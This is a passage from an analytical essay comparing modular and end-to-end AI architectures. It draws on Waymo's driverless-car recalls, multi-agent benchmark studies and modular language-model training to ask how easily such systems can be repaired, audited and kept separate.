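Engineers have been trying both designs on real roads for more than 30 years. In 1989 ALVINN, a small end-to-end neural network, turned images from a camera and a laser range finder directly into steering commands, and by 1992 it could follow a highway at up to 70 miles an hour. Boss, a modular car, won a US government contest over a 60-mile urban course in 2007. Both examples appear in Kapse's (2026) review of the field, *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*.

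Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs more than 4,000 driverless cars in the United States. When it recalls them over a safety defect, it files a public report that gives the dates, the fault and the remedy. These reports are unusually good evidence of how hard it is to patch a large AI system.

### The older chain, and why some companies left it

The older design is a chain of stages. Perception finds the objects around the car, prediction estimates where each one will go, planning chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering and braking. Suppose a cyclist is about to swing out around a parked van. Perception passes on labelled boxes for the cyclist and the van, with their positions and speeds, prediction draws the cyclist's likely path, and planning slows the car. If the car passes too close, engineers can look through these messages for the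 faulty stage, as they would with the payment assistant's records.

The boxes also omit details such as the cyclist's glance over the shoulder. Guan and colleagues add that each stage may have the wrong objective. Engineers tune perception for detection scores that have little to do with good planning, and prediction may produce forecasts that the planner cannot use. Wu and colleagues measured a case of the same problem in their experiment, where better distance estimates led to worse car detection.

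Tesla gave up this modular design around 2023. *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, a December 2025 article in Understanding AI, quotes Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, as saying that the company had used an explicit, modular approach "because it was so much easier to debug", but that "codifying human values was really difficult". A programmer would have to specify, for example, how far a car may cross the centre line to give a cyclist room when another car is approaching. A network can learn such judgements from recorded driving.

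Elluswamy's remark about debugging is fairly strong evidence, because Tesla has no commercial reason to praise a design it dropped. But it supports only one part of the case for modules, that they make faults easier to find.

Wayve, a British company founded in 2017, also rejected the approach of splitting driving into components and largely engineering them by hand, which its chief executive, Alex Kendall, called classical robotics. It trained a single network for the whole task and argues that this network adapts more easily to new cities. However, Wayve's diagram of its system includes a "safety expert sub-system". Understanding AI could not find out how this sub-system works, but suspected that Wayve and Tesla play down the modular parts of their designs.

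### Waymo's design

Waymo uses a few large parts and trains them together. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a post from December 2025, describes three:

- The *sensor fusion encoder* combines cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It works quickly, for cases such as a child stepping out from behind a parked car.
- The *driving vision-language model*, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes from camera images. If a vehicle is on fire ahead and the lane beside it is clear, this model can prompt the car to turn around anyway.
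- The *world decoder* takes the output of both, predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path for the car.

The parts of Waymo's system exchange learned vectors, and the error signal passes back through all of them in training. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving. The system also produces readable output, such as objects and road layout, which Waymo uses for safety checks, simulation and scoring. A separate onboard validation layer checks each proposed path before the car follows it.

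The readable objects make perception easier to test. If engineers know what was in a recorded scene, they can check whether the encoder found it all. They learn less about planning, because the decoder also receives the vectors. The object list may show the cyclist in the right place while the decoder gives the cyclist little weight because of something in the vectors. Waymo made the interface leaky on purpose so that the extra information would reach the decoder.

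In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026), Waymo says that the industry's early collections of specialised modules, with separate ones for pedestrians, car tracking and traffic lights, became "modular spaghetti" that nobody could maintain at scale. Waymo therefore prefers fewer, larger models, but it refuses to put everything into a single network because people cannot easily see how such a network reaches its decisions.

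The two lessons are compatible. The complaint about many small modules is that engineers had to keep the many connections between them consistent, which made patching harder. The refusal to use a single network is about auditing, since an inspector would have nothing to check between the cameras and the steering. Waymo gives no maintenance figures to support the complaint. The trouble may also have come from how the industry divided its systems, since it split them by processing step, which Parnas warned against.

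Waymo's head of research, Dragomir Anguelov, was less definite than the company's posts. He said a few large components simplify development, but that there is "no consensus yet if it should be one component".

### How Waymo corrects and checks its driver

Waymo describes patching as a loop. A model called the Critic flags bad driving in records of real trips. Waymo generates better behaviour for those situations, retrains the driving model on it, and tests the result in simulation, where the Critic checks the correction. After a safety review, Waymo decides whether to release the retrained model. Developers usually repair monolithic models this way. The model in the car is a smaller copy that learns from a larger one, so engineers also have to make sure that the smaller model learns the correction.

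Waymo's driver, simulator and Critic all come from the same underlying model. Waymo says a driver without a good critic risks "grading its own homework", but a critic built from the same model may miss the same problems as the driver. Waymo also uses human judgement and several other kinds of evaluation, which should reduce this risk.

The validation layer is also more complex than a list of rules. Waymo says it checks paths against physical limits and traffic laws and acts as a "hard backstop", but also calls it "AI-based" and says it draws on reinforcement learning. An auditor can easily test a rule such as "never exceed the speed limit", but whether the layer recognises every closed lane is an empirical question, much like the one about the driver itself.

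### GM's compound design

General Motors made a similar case in March 2026. *Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026) compares modular chains, pure end-to-end systems, end-to-end systems with guardrails, and GM's preferred "compound" design. GM trains shared encoders end to end. A perception decoder produces readable tracks and maps, which the path planner receives along with the learned vectors. Guardrails then check the planned path for physical limits, drivable space and safe distances.

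The label may be misleading, because Schiestle and Imbrie would count the parts that GM trains together as one model. Under their definition, the system is compound because of its guardrails.

Agarwal argues that guardrails around a pure end-to-end model make it safer but leave it hard to inspect, and that readable intermediate output lets engineers test components and trace faults. That is plausible, but he reports no tests of how much faster GM finds or corrects a fault. GM also plans to derive all its products, including driver assistance and driverless cars, from one general system, so improvements to that system would reach every product and mistakes could too.

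Each of these companies is arguing for its own product. Investors gave Wayve a billion dollars after it pitched a radical break with older designs. Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, said pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Axios reported the interview in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* and noted that stricter standards would favour Waymo because of its long head start.

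### What does outside research add?

Kapse's October 2026 review compares the two designs and offers a way to choose between them. A designer answers 12 yes-or-no questions, and each "yes" counts as a vote for one or more designs. Kapse applied the questions to ten systems built between 1989 and 2023 and reported that the method recommended the right design for seven of them.

Four of the seven were exact matches, and all four were modular or hybrid systems. The other three were end-to-end systems for which the method recommended a hybrid, which Kapse counted as partly right. The method never recommended an end-to-end design, although six of the ten systems had one. The scoring almost guarantees this result, because each kind of end-to-end design can receive only one vote, while a hybrid can receive six and a modular design seven.

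The questions also build in unproven assumptions. One question is whether engineers must be able to trace a failure to a component, and a "yes" counts in favor of a modular design, which assumes that modular designs make failures traceable. Kapse adds that a company can replace a perception model "without revalidating the full pipeline", but gives no experimental evidence. The review is a useful summary of what engineers believe about the two designs, but it does not test those beliefs.

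Published test scores do not settle the question either. Many studies measure how closely a planned path matches the one a human driver took in a recording. Guan and colleagues explain that a high score can mislead because a car that drifts slightly from the recorded path enters situations the recording does not contain, and the other vehicles in the recording do not react to it. Simulators in which the traffic responds are better, but their results depend on how realistic the simulator is.

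Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, partly support modular design. When services have fixed interfaces and each meets its specification, engineers can secure them separately and update one without securing the whole system again. But more capable cars need stages that influence one another in both directions. For instance, whether a driver in the next lane will make room depends partly on whether the car starts to move over, so the prediction and the plan depend on each other. The loop can then settle on bad behaviour even when every message between the stages is valid. They conclude that checking modules separately "reaches its limits" in such systems.

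End-to-end planners have no better guarantees. According to Guan and colleagues, most published work reports improved test scores, and formal proof is much less developed. They expect practical systems to need an outside layer that checks each plan, as Waymo's does. A layer that acts only on finished plans can prevent a collision but doesn't improve the planner. Including the layer in training can improve the planner but makes the layer harder to certify. A layer that is too strict may make the car freeze in traffic, while one that is too lenient adds little protection.

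Guan and colleagues therefore want researchers to report how often the layer intervenes and what happens when it does. A low intervention rate may mean that the planner is good or that the layer is missing bad plans.

### Waymo's recalls as a test of patching

A recall of a driverless car usually means a software update or a limit on where it may drive, and the car doesn't have to go to a garage. The table shows four recalls from 2025 and 2026.

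| Fault | First known incident | Correction | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving on past stopped school buses | 22 September 2025 | Software, on all cars by 17 November 2025 | More cars passed buses, and the regulator is investigating |
| Driving into freeway construction zones | 11 April 2026 | Software, on all cars by 29 June 2026 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes again in the autumn |
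| Entering flooded, faster roads | 20 April 2026 | Limits on driving, the same day | Waymo was still developing a final remedy in May |
| Driving in closed freeway lanes | October 2026 | Software on 6 November, then no freeway driving | No final remedy by 30 November |

The school bus fault shows how a change in one part of a system can cause trouble in another. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, its cars already had features that stop them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses, and these had not caused the problem before. A software release dated 20 August 2025 then changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. After that, when a car had stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes treated the car as being in the way, and it drove on while the bus's lights were still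 flashing.

Engineers who had tested only the new predictions might have found nothing wrong, because the fault appeared when an older feature acted on them. The fault also fits Ullrich and colleagues' description of valid messages that together produce bad behaviour. But Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, within weeks of the first known incident, and could explain it in terms of predictions and priorities. They might not have been able to diagnose it so specifically in an undivided network.

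Waymo decided on 30 October to release the correction outside its normal schedule and finished installing it on all 3,067 affected cars 18 days later. That was eight weeks after the first known incident. Police had issued 12 citations by then, and no collisions had occurred.

### Did the school bus correction hold?

The Austin school district reported another violation on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update.

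The incident count alone cannot show that the patch failed, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the update was complete, and the regulator kept counting for much longer afterwards. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), and the inquiry has not reached a finding.

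At least one later incident had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes what happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a question to a remote human assistant: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. (Five other vehicles passed the same bus.)

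The November correction concerned how the car weighs blocking a bus against staying still, so it could not have prevented a wrong answer from a person. It may have worked as intended even though the behaviour it was meant to stop continued. The incident also shows the value of a readable interface. The car sent the assistant a plain question and received a plain answer, so investigators could see at once where the error entered.

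### The closed lanes

Waymo has had more trouble with closed freeway lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases from the spring of 2026. Six cars in Phoenix drove past signs that closed a ramp, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo said the system sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, and that both could happen at once.

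A fix therefore had to change both recognition and priorities. The June update changed both, and also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

Waymo's cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to the new filing, as reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 6 November Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the same filing, quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three more cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones. California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway trips across the country. It recalled all 4,488 of its driverless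 cars and was still working on a remedy at the end of November, more than seven months after the first incident in Phoenix.

The autumn incidents may have had a different cause from those in the spring, so the June correction may have fixed the fault it targeted, but workers behind the cones face the same danger either way. Closed lanes can be marked with many arrangements of signs, cones and vehicles, and engineers who fix the system's recognition of one arrangement have little assurance that it will recognise the next. The misreading of "1.250" is much easier to fix, because someone can list the number formats in use.

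Waymo corrected another fault before it filed the recall, completing the update on 6 November. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision in which a car followed a police officer's directions at an intersection and something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. In August, the company had said that its vision-language model helps with an officer's hand signals. The model may well have read the signal correctly, but the car also had to handle losing sight of the officer.

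### The fastest repairs were limits on driving

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mile-an-hour speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Perception had therefore worked, and the fault was in how the car responded. The same day, without waiting for a fix to the driving software, Waymo changed its maps and weather controls to keep cars away from faster roads where flooding was likely.

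Withdrawing from freeways works in the same way. The limit is easy to read and change, and it needs little retesting because a car that never uses a freeway cannot enter a closed freeway lane. However, passengers lose part of the service. Like the payment assistant's list of approved accounts, these limits do not depend on how the learned system is divided, so their success is not evidence that dividing it helps.

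The validation layer is also outside the driving model, yet cars passed school buses and entered closed lanes. If the layer checked those paths, it must have allowed them. The road ahead was often clear, so physical limits would not have ruled them out. To reject them, the layer would have had to detect the bus's signals or the lane closure independently.

All these recalls concern one company's design. They show that a partly modular system can take months to repair, but not whether a single network would have taken longer.

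### Why the safety figures do not settle it

Waymo says its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure Rivers cited in November 2026. In December 2025 the company claimed a more than tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries, after well over 100 million driverless miles. Both figures are Waymo's own, and they compare its cars with human drivers rather than one design with another.

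Waymo's cars differ from Tesla's in much more than architecture. Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo also uses lidar, radar and detailed maps. Waymo calls multiple types of sensor "indispensable" and treats the maps as another input. Its cars can also contact remote staff for help, and the company keeps them off roads it considers too risky. Any of these differences could account for part of Waymo's low crash rate. Measuring the effect of architecture would require two fleets with the same sensors, maps, roads and remote staff that differ only in how the driving system is divided and trained.

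Cars with a low crash rate can also have a serious, uncorrected fault. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, so they did not affect its crash figures. California's regulator still called Waymo's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering places where people were working.

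## What does separation cost, and why do developers merge components?

Waymo passes learned vectors between the parts of its driving model because a list of labelled objects would leave out details that good driving depends on. In any divided AI system, an interface may similarly drop information that a later component needs. Parts trained separately may also work badly together, several components may do the same job, and every message between them takes time to write and read. If these problems are serious enough, developers merge the parts, even if that makes the system harder to repair or inspect.

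### How much can a narrow interface lose?

Suppose the payment assistant can do four things with a bill: pay it in full, pay it minus a credit, return it as a duplicate, or report it as a suspected fraud. Each is the right action for a quarter of the bills. The reader sees the whole document but can send the planner only one bit, a 0 or a 1. The planner can link one action to each message, so there are two actions it never takes. It handles at most two of the four situations correctly:

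2 / 4 = 50 per cent

Choosing at random would not raise this limit, and neither would a better reader or planner. With two bits, the reader could send four different messages, which would raise the limit to 100 per cent.

If some situations are more common than others, a one-bit interface can at best handle the two most common ones. If the four situations make up 60, 30, 6 and 4 per cent of bills, the assistant can handle at most 90 per cent of bills correctly. The company might be pleased with that score even though the assistant never reported a fraud.

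The example illustrates the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory that Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply to teams of language models. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything that a single model could see, and *M* a message that a component produces from *C* alone. Then

I(*Y*; *M*) ≤ I(*Y*; *C*)

where I(*Y*; *X*) is how much knowing *X* reduces uncertainty about *Y*, measured in bits. In the example, the document removes all 2 bits of uncertainty about the right action, and the message removes at most 1. In plain terms, summarising or reformatting information cannot add anything to it about the answer. The same holds for mistakes. A model that sees *C* could write the message *M* itself and then act on it just as the next component would, so its lowest possible error rate is no higher than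 that component's.

The theorem allows for boundaries that lose no useful information. If the planner only had to choose between paying a bill and holding it, one bit could carry everything it needed. The theorem also assumes the best possible use of the information, but real models often overlook things in long or confusing documents, so a short summary may serve the next component better than the whole file. The comparison also changes if a component gathers new information, for example by searching the company's records.

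### Are several agents better than one?

Researchers have tested these ideas on agents, which are language models that repeatedly choose an action, such as a web search, and use the result to choose the next. Teams of agents usually use more computation than a single agent, which can make teams look better than they are. Tran and Kiela therefore gave single agents and teams the same maximum number of reasoning tokens. They tested four models on two sets of questions that each required several facts to answer.

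With 1,000 reasoning tokens, single agents answered 41.8 per cent of the questions correctly on average. A chain, in which a planner split each question into steps for a series of workers, answered 37.9 per cent correctly. With 10,000 tokens, the single agents scored 42.6 per cent and the chain 38.7. Three other kinds of team, in which every member received the whole question, scored 42.0 to 42.3 per cent. A fourth kind, which split the question into parallel subtasks, scored 39.9. This suggests that dividing the question did more harm than adding agents.

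The chain also sometimes wrote down the right answer while reasoning but left it out of its final reply. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, this happened in 23 of the 124 questions that only the single agent got right. The single agent made the same mistake in 9 of the 72 questions that only the chain got right. The chain did better than the single agent when the researchers replaced 70 per cent of the text's tokens with random ones, although the single agent led when they replaced 30 per cent.

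Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, covering 260 combinations of model, test and design. They compared one agent with four kinds of team, using the same tools, prompts and maximum total number of steps.

| Task | One agent | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | about 55% |
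| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | about 21% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | about 56% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| Correcting software | 52.2% | 51.1% | 44.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | 17.0% |

The average change from using a team was −0.3 per cent across all the tests and team designs. The middle column makes teams look better than they would in practice, because a developer would have to know in advance which design would do best.

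Financial analysis divides naturally into separate tasks. One agent read the news about a merger, another read the companies' official filings, a third considered the effects on operations, and a coordinator combined their findings. A single agent had to do all this in turn and covered less. In the Minecraft test, by contrast, a single agent could build a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting the result. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. Only the third agent did necessary work, and the agents spent effort on messaging that they should have spent on planning.

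The teams needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as the single agent. Kim and colleagues also report that agents working independently amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 when a coordinator checked their results. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures. The share of tasks that failed rose much less, by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3.

Kim and colleagues estimate that teams of agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds at about 45 per cent of tasks. The estimate is rough because it depends on an effect they could not distinguish from zero, and one team design improved on a single agent's 62.9 per cent success rate in office tasks. If it is approximately right, teams will be worthwhile for fewer tasks as models improve. The models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are already well behind the best available.

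A design that does worse on average may still be the best for a particular job. *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt six published multi-agent designs with the same model, GPT-4.1, and compared them with a single agent on 3,302 tasks of ten kinds. The single agent got 76.7 per cent right. EvoAgent, which repeatedly revises its agents' instructions, got 79.7 per cent right but used 27 per cent more tokens. The other five designs scored 1.7 to 8.8 points below the single agent.

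One of those five, ChatEval, used more than four times as many tokens as the single agent. On 371 mathematics problems where the researchers could compare ChatEval's first and last answers, 36 answers changed from right to wrong and only 6 from wrong to right.

Another, Jarvis, was 7 points behind overall. But it solved 77 of a separate set of 165 tasks that involved searching the web, opening files and using tools, while the single agent solved 62. It also used 28 per cent fewer tokens. Each system attempted these tasks only once, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. In Jarvis, a controller plans the work and hands pieces of it to other agents, which suits a task made of distinct lookups.

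For the payment assistant, these results favour dividing the work by bill. A hundred agents could each read one bill, because no bill depends on another. Deciding which bills to pay from a limited bank balance is more like the Minecraft task, since every choice affects what the company can afford next.

### Can developers assemble one language model from separate parts?

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, divided the training of a language model so that organisations could contribute to it without sharing their data:

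1. The developers train a model on public text.
2. Each data owner takes a copy, freezes it, and trains a new expert beside the original layers on private data.
3. The developers combine everyone's experts in one mixture-of-experts network.
4. If an owner withdraws its data, the developers delete its expert.

Deleting the expert completely removes the private data's influence, because no other part was trained on that data. Complete removal isn't guaranteed in GRAM, because its core is also trained on the sensitive text.

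The experts work together only because each owner trains against the same frozen model. Without that step, a network with four experts averaged 38.8 on 24 tests, barely above the 36.9 of the public model alone. The full method averaged 47.8. Shi and colleagues trained an ordinary network of the same type on all the data together. It scored 46.3 with the same amount of computing and 51.5 with twice as much, which was enough to cover all the data. Separation therefore lowered the average score only for a developer with enough computing power for the longer run, by nearly 4 points. The gap was widest in programming, where FlexOlmo scored 17.3 and the longer run 27.0.

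A model built this way also takes more computation to run. A version with three experts used 2.5 times as much per answer as an ordinary model built from the same starting point.

*Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to the later stages of training, when a model learns to follow instructions, use tools and refuse harmful requests. The researchers trained experts for mathematics, programming, tool use and safety, then added them to an existing assistant.

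| Method | Overall | Programming | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate experts, joined by a router | 49.1 | 49.9 | 94.0 | 38.7 |
| Full retraining on all the data | 50.5 | 59.6 | 90.4 | 43.2 |
| Further training of the original model | 45.3 | 42.9 | 93.1 | 38.8 |
| Separate models with averaged weights | 6.5 | 0.4 | 9.1 | 5.9 |

Separate experts came within 1.4 points of full retraining overall, despite doing much worse in programming. They did better on safety, probably because later training in mathematics and programming could not weaken what the safety expert had learned. The last row shows one result of merging poorly matched parts.

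Morrison and colleagues then replaced the programming expert with one trained on newer data and retrained only that expert and the small router. The programming score rose from 33.4 to 49.9, and no other category fell by more than half a point. This is close to replacing a module in ordinary software, but they were improving a skill, not correcting a particular fault, and individual answers could have got worse even where the average was stable.

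They also had to let the experts change shared layers to get these results. When they froze all the shared layers, as FlexOlmo does, the tool-use expert scored 20.3, little better than a model with no such training. It scored 46.4 when they let it change the layers that process incoming and outgoing words. The mathematics and programming experts could change every shared layer in their last stage of training, and the researchers averaged the different versions of those layers when they combined the experts. Each expert may therefore leave traces in weights that all of them use, so a developer who deletes one can no longer claim to have removed everything it learned.

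Separate experts save the most when developers update a model often. Suppose they add *n* subjects one at a time, and each takes one unit of training. Retraining on everything at every addition takes

1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2

units, and training only the new expert takes *n*. For ten subjects that is 55 units against 10. The saving disappears when the developers want a better base model, because they then have to retrain every expert. The base model acts as a design rule, and like other design rules it is expensive to change.

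### Why do developers merge parts that work?

A loss of one or two points matters a great deal to a company whose customers want the most capable model. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. His argument is a more general reason to expect divided designs to lose.

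In 1997 a program that relied on massive search beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to give computers an understanding of the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later, and Sutton saw similar patterns in speech recognition and computer vision. Built-in knowledge helps at first, but progress then levels off while computation keeps getting cheaper.

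An interface is one way to build human knowledge into a system. The payment record reflects the company's belief that four facts about a bill are enough. A network trained to go straight from page to payment might learn that the wording or layout matters too. But Sutton objected to hand-coded content, not to every kind of division. FlexOlmo's experts learn from data, and their developers can use as much computation as they have, so his argument is weaker against them than against a hand-written list of objects in a self-driving car. He also chose his examples of success and failure after the fact, so they cannot show how long a particular interface will remain useful.

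Schiestle and Imbrie describe several systems in which developers later absorbed separate components into a model. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had one network to propose moves and another to judge positions. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, did both with a single network and beat AlphaGo 100 games to 0. It surpassed its predecessors after 72 hours of training on 4 specialised chips, whereas AlphaGo had trained for months and used 48.

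The merger was not the only cause, because AlphaGo Zero also learned without records of human games. The developers kept the search procedure, which looked ahead at possible moves, as a separate component.

Step-by-step reasoning moved from a system into a model in a different way. Users had found that language models solved more problems when prompted to work through the steps. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to train its o1 model to do this by default. Users didn't have to write the prompt anymore, but engineers could no longer change the behaviour just by editing a prompt.

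Developers have also merged safety components into the model itself. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety used steering as a separate, adjustable control to strengthen or weaken traits such as honesty while a model was running. Later work used the same idea in training to interrupt the internal patterns that lead to harmful output. Schiestle and Imbrie report that this resisted attacks better than training the model to refuse, with only a small loss of helpfulness. The merged version may be safer, but an engineer who finds a fault in it has to change the model's weights again.

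Schiestle and Imbrie chose these cases to illustrate absorption, so they do not show how often it happens. They also describe the opposite process, in which a new model leads people to build new systems around it. When language models became able to use information in their prompts, developers added search tools that supplied relevant documents. Ant Group researchers later combined the search and writing components in a single model called OneGen, though there was no evidence of wide adoption when Schiestle and Imbrie wrote in 2025. Developers therefore tend to add separate components around the newest abilities while merging older ones.

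Another boundary separates an AI that advises from the person who acts. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that systems restricted to giving information will be less intelligent, efficient and economically valuable than agents that act and learn from the results. For example, a company that requires a person to approve every payment its AI assistant proposes must wait for each approval and pay the approver's wages. Its competitors can avoid both the delay and the wages by letting the assistant make payments itself.

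One objection to Gwern's argument is that tools and agents specialise more than they compete, because most of an agent's ability may come from a large model that learned to predict fixed data. The argument also gives developers little reason to avoid modules themselves, since an agent can act without human approval and still send every payment through a separate program that checks the account.

The business scholar Clayton Christensen argued that integrated products win as long as even the best ones fall short of what customers need, because their makers can adjust every part to suit the others. Once products are good enough, customers care more about price, convenience and choice, and makers of interchangeable parts gain the advantage. On this view, companies may soon buy invoice-reading software as an interchangeable part, because further accuracy is worth little to them, while models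 for scientific research may stay integrated for longer.

Companies can't easily predict what customers will consider good enough. The agent experiments also seem to conflict with Christensen's argument, since Kim and colleagues found that teams of agents help most when a single agent does badly. But those teams used extra computation to gain accuracy, whereas Christensen was describing customers who accept lower performance in return for flexibility. A company might have good reasons to divide a system in either situation.

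### What keeps components separate?

Developers cannot absorb components that belong to others, such as a bank's payment system or a supplier's private database, into a model's weights, and the contents of these systems change every day. Shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol let many firms offer connectors to these services, which a company can combine with different models. This keeps the services separate from the model but does not make the model itself any more modular.

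Specialised models can also be cheaper than general ones. Schiestle and Imbrie point to Command R, which Cohere trained to answer questions from retrieved documents. They suggest that models made for a particular kind of system could outcompete larger general models in that system. A firm that only needs to read invoices has no reason to pay for a larger general model unless that model reads invoices better.

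Customers' demand for control over data is a stronger reason to keep components separate. Shi and colleagues note that hospitals and banks are often not allowed to send their data to an outside developer, and may have to remove its influence from a model when their right to use it expires. A coding assistant may need to draw on different private code for different employees. Toxic text can be useful in a model that detects abuse but unwanted in one that talks to the public. These customers have legal and commercial reasons to want detachable parts, whether or not they care about AI safety.

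Certification could encourage separation as well. Under the EU's AI Act, a substantial modification to a high-risk system triggers a new assessment, so a provider benefits if it can show that a change affects only one component. Liability could encourage either separation or merging. A log of what passed between components helps a supplier prove that its own component worked properly. But a customer who suffers a loss may prefer to have bought everything from one firm, which cannot blame another supplier.

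A company that divides its product into clear modules also makes the product easier to copy. Ethiraj, Levinthal and Roy studied this with simulated firms in *The Dual Role of Modularity* (2008). They compared a fully modular design, a nearly modular one with a few links between modules, and one with links scattered throughout, all with the same total number of links. The firms first improved their own designs, and then the weaker firms copied the stronger ones.

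Firms with modular and nearly modular designs improved about equally, and both gained much more than firms whose designs had scattered links. But imitators eroded the lead of the best firms with modular designs, while the best firms with nearly modular designs stayed ahead. Ethiraj and colleagues concluded that a few links between modules gave innovators the best balance between improving their designs and protecting them from imitation. IBM's experience with System/360 fits this result, because its simple interfaces helped rivals sell compatible devices.

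For an AI company, the most profitable design may therefore have clean interfaces with a few dependencies that outsiders cannot see. Those dependencies would protect the company from imitators but surprise an engineer who replaced a component or an auditor who trusted the specification. The simulation did not model AI companies, so this is only a plausible incentive. However, Pil and Cohen argue that the simplicity that helps imitators also helps the original firm search for improvements faster and more reliably, so it may stay ahead by continuing to innovate.

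### What would change the incentive?

Suppliers could easily satisfy a rule that only required "modular design" without making their systems easier to repair. A supplier could put a prompt template in front of a single network and call the result a compound system, or connect two networks with vectors that nobody else can interpret. A buyer or regulator would do better to test the properties it wants and let suppliers choose how to provide them.

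| What the buyer wants | A test it could require |
|---|---|
| To replace a component | An outside engineer installs another supplier's version, and the whole system passes its tests |
| To correct a fault | The supplier corrects a fault that the buyer has chosen, and lists the cases that worked before and now fail |
| To know what crosses a boundary | An auditor swaps or removes messages, including vectors, and measures the effect |
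| To remove knowledge | An auditor deletes the relevant part, then tries to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning |

To give suppliers a reason to pass the tests, the buyer could withhold part of the price until they did. The buyer could also repeat the tests after each major update so that a supplier could not merge the components later. If a single network passed the test for correcting faults, the buyer would have no reason to reject it for lacking separate components.

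The standard would also have to deal with imitation. A company that is the only one to publish its interfaces gives its rivals an advantage. If every bidder for a contract has to support replacement, none loses the contract by doing so, although newcomers may still find the leaders easier to copy. For audits, suppliers could show internal details to an inspector bound by confidentiality instead of publishing them.

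Buyers would have to decide how much performance to give up, and the answer depends on where the boundary lies. A strict record between the parts of a system that interpret a bill may leave out the sentence that explains a credit. A check between the planner and the bank only decides whether to send or hold the payment. The checking program can examine everything it needs and pass on its decision in a single bit, so requiring this boundary need not reduce accuracy. The check may still delay some payments, and staff have to deal with the ones it holds.
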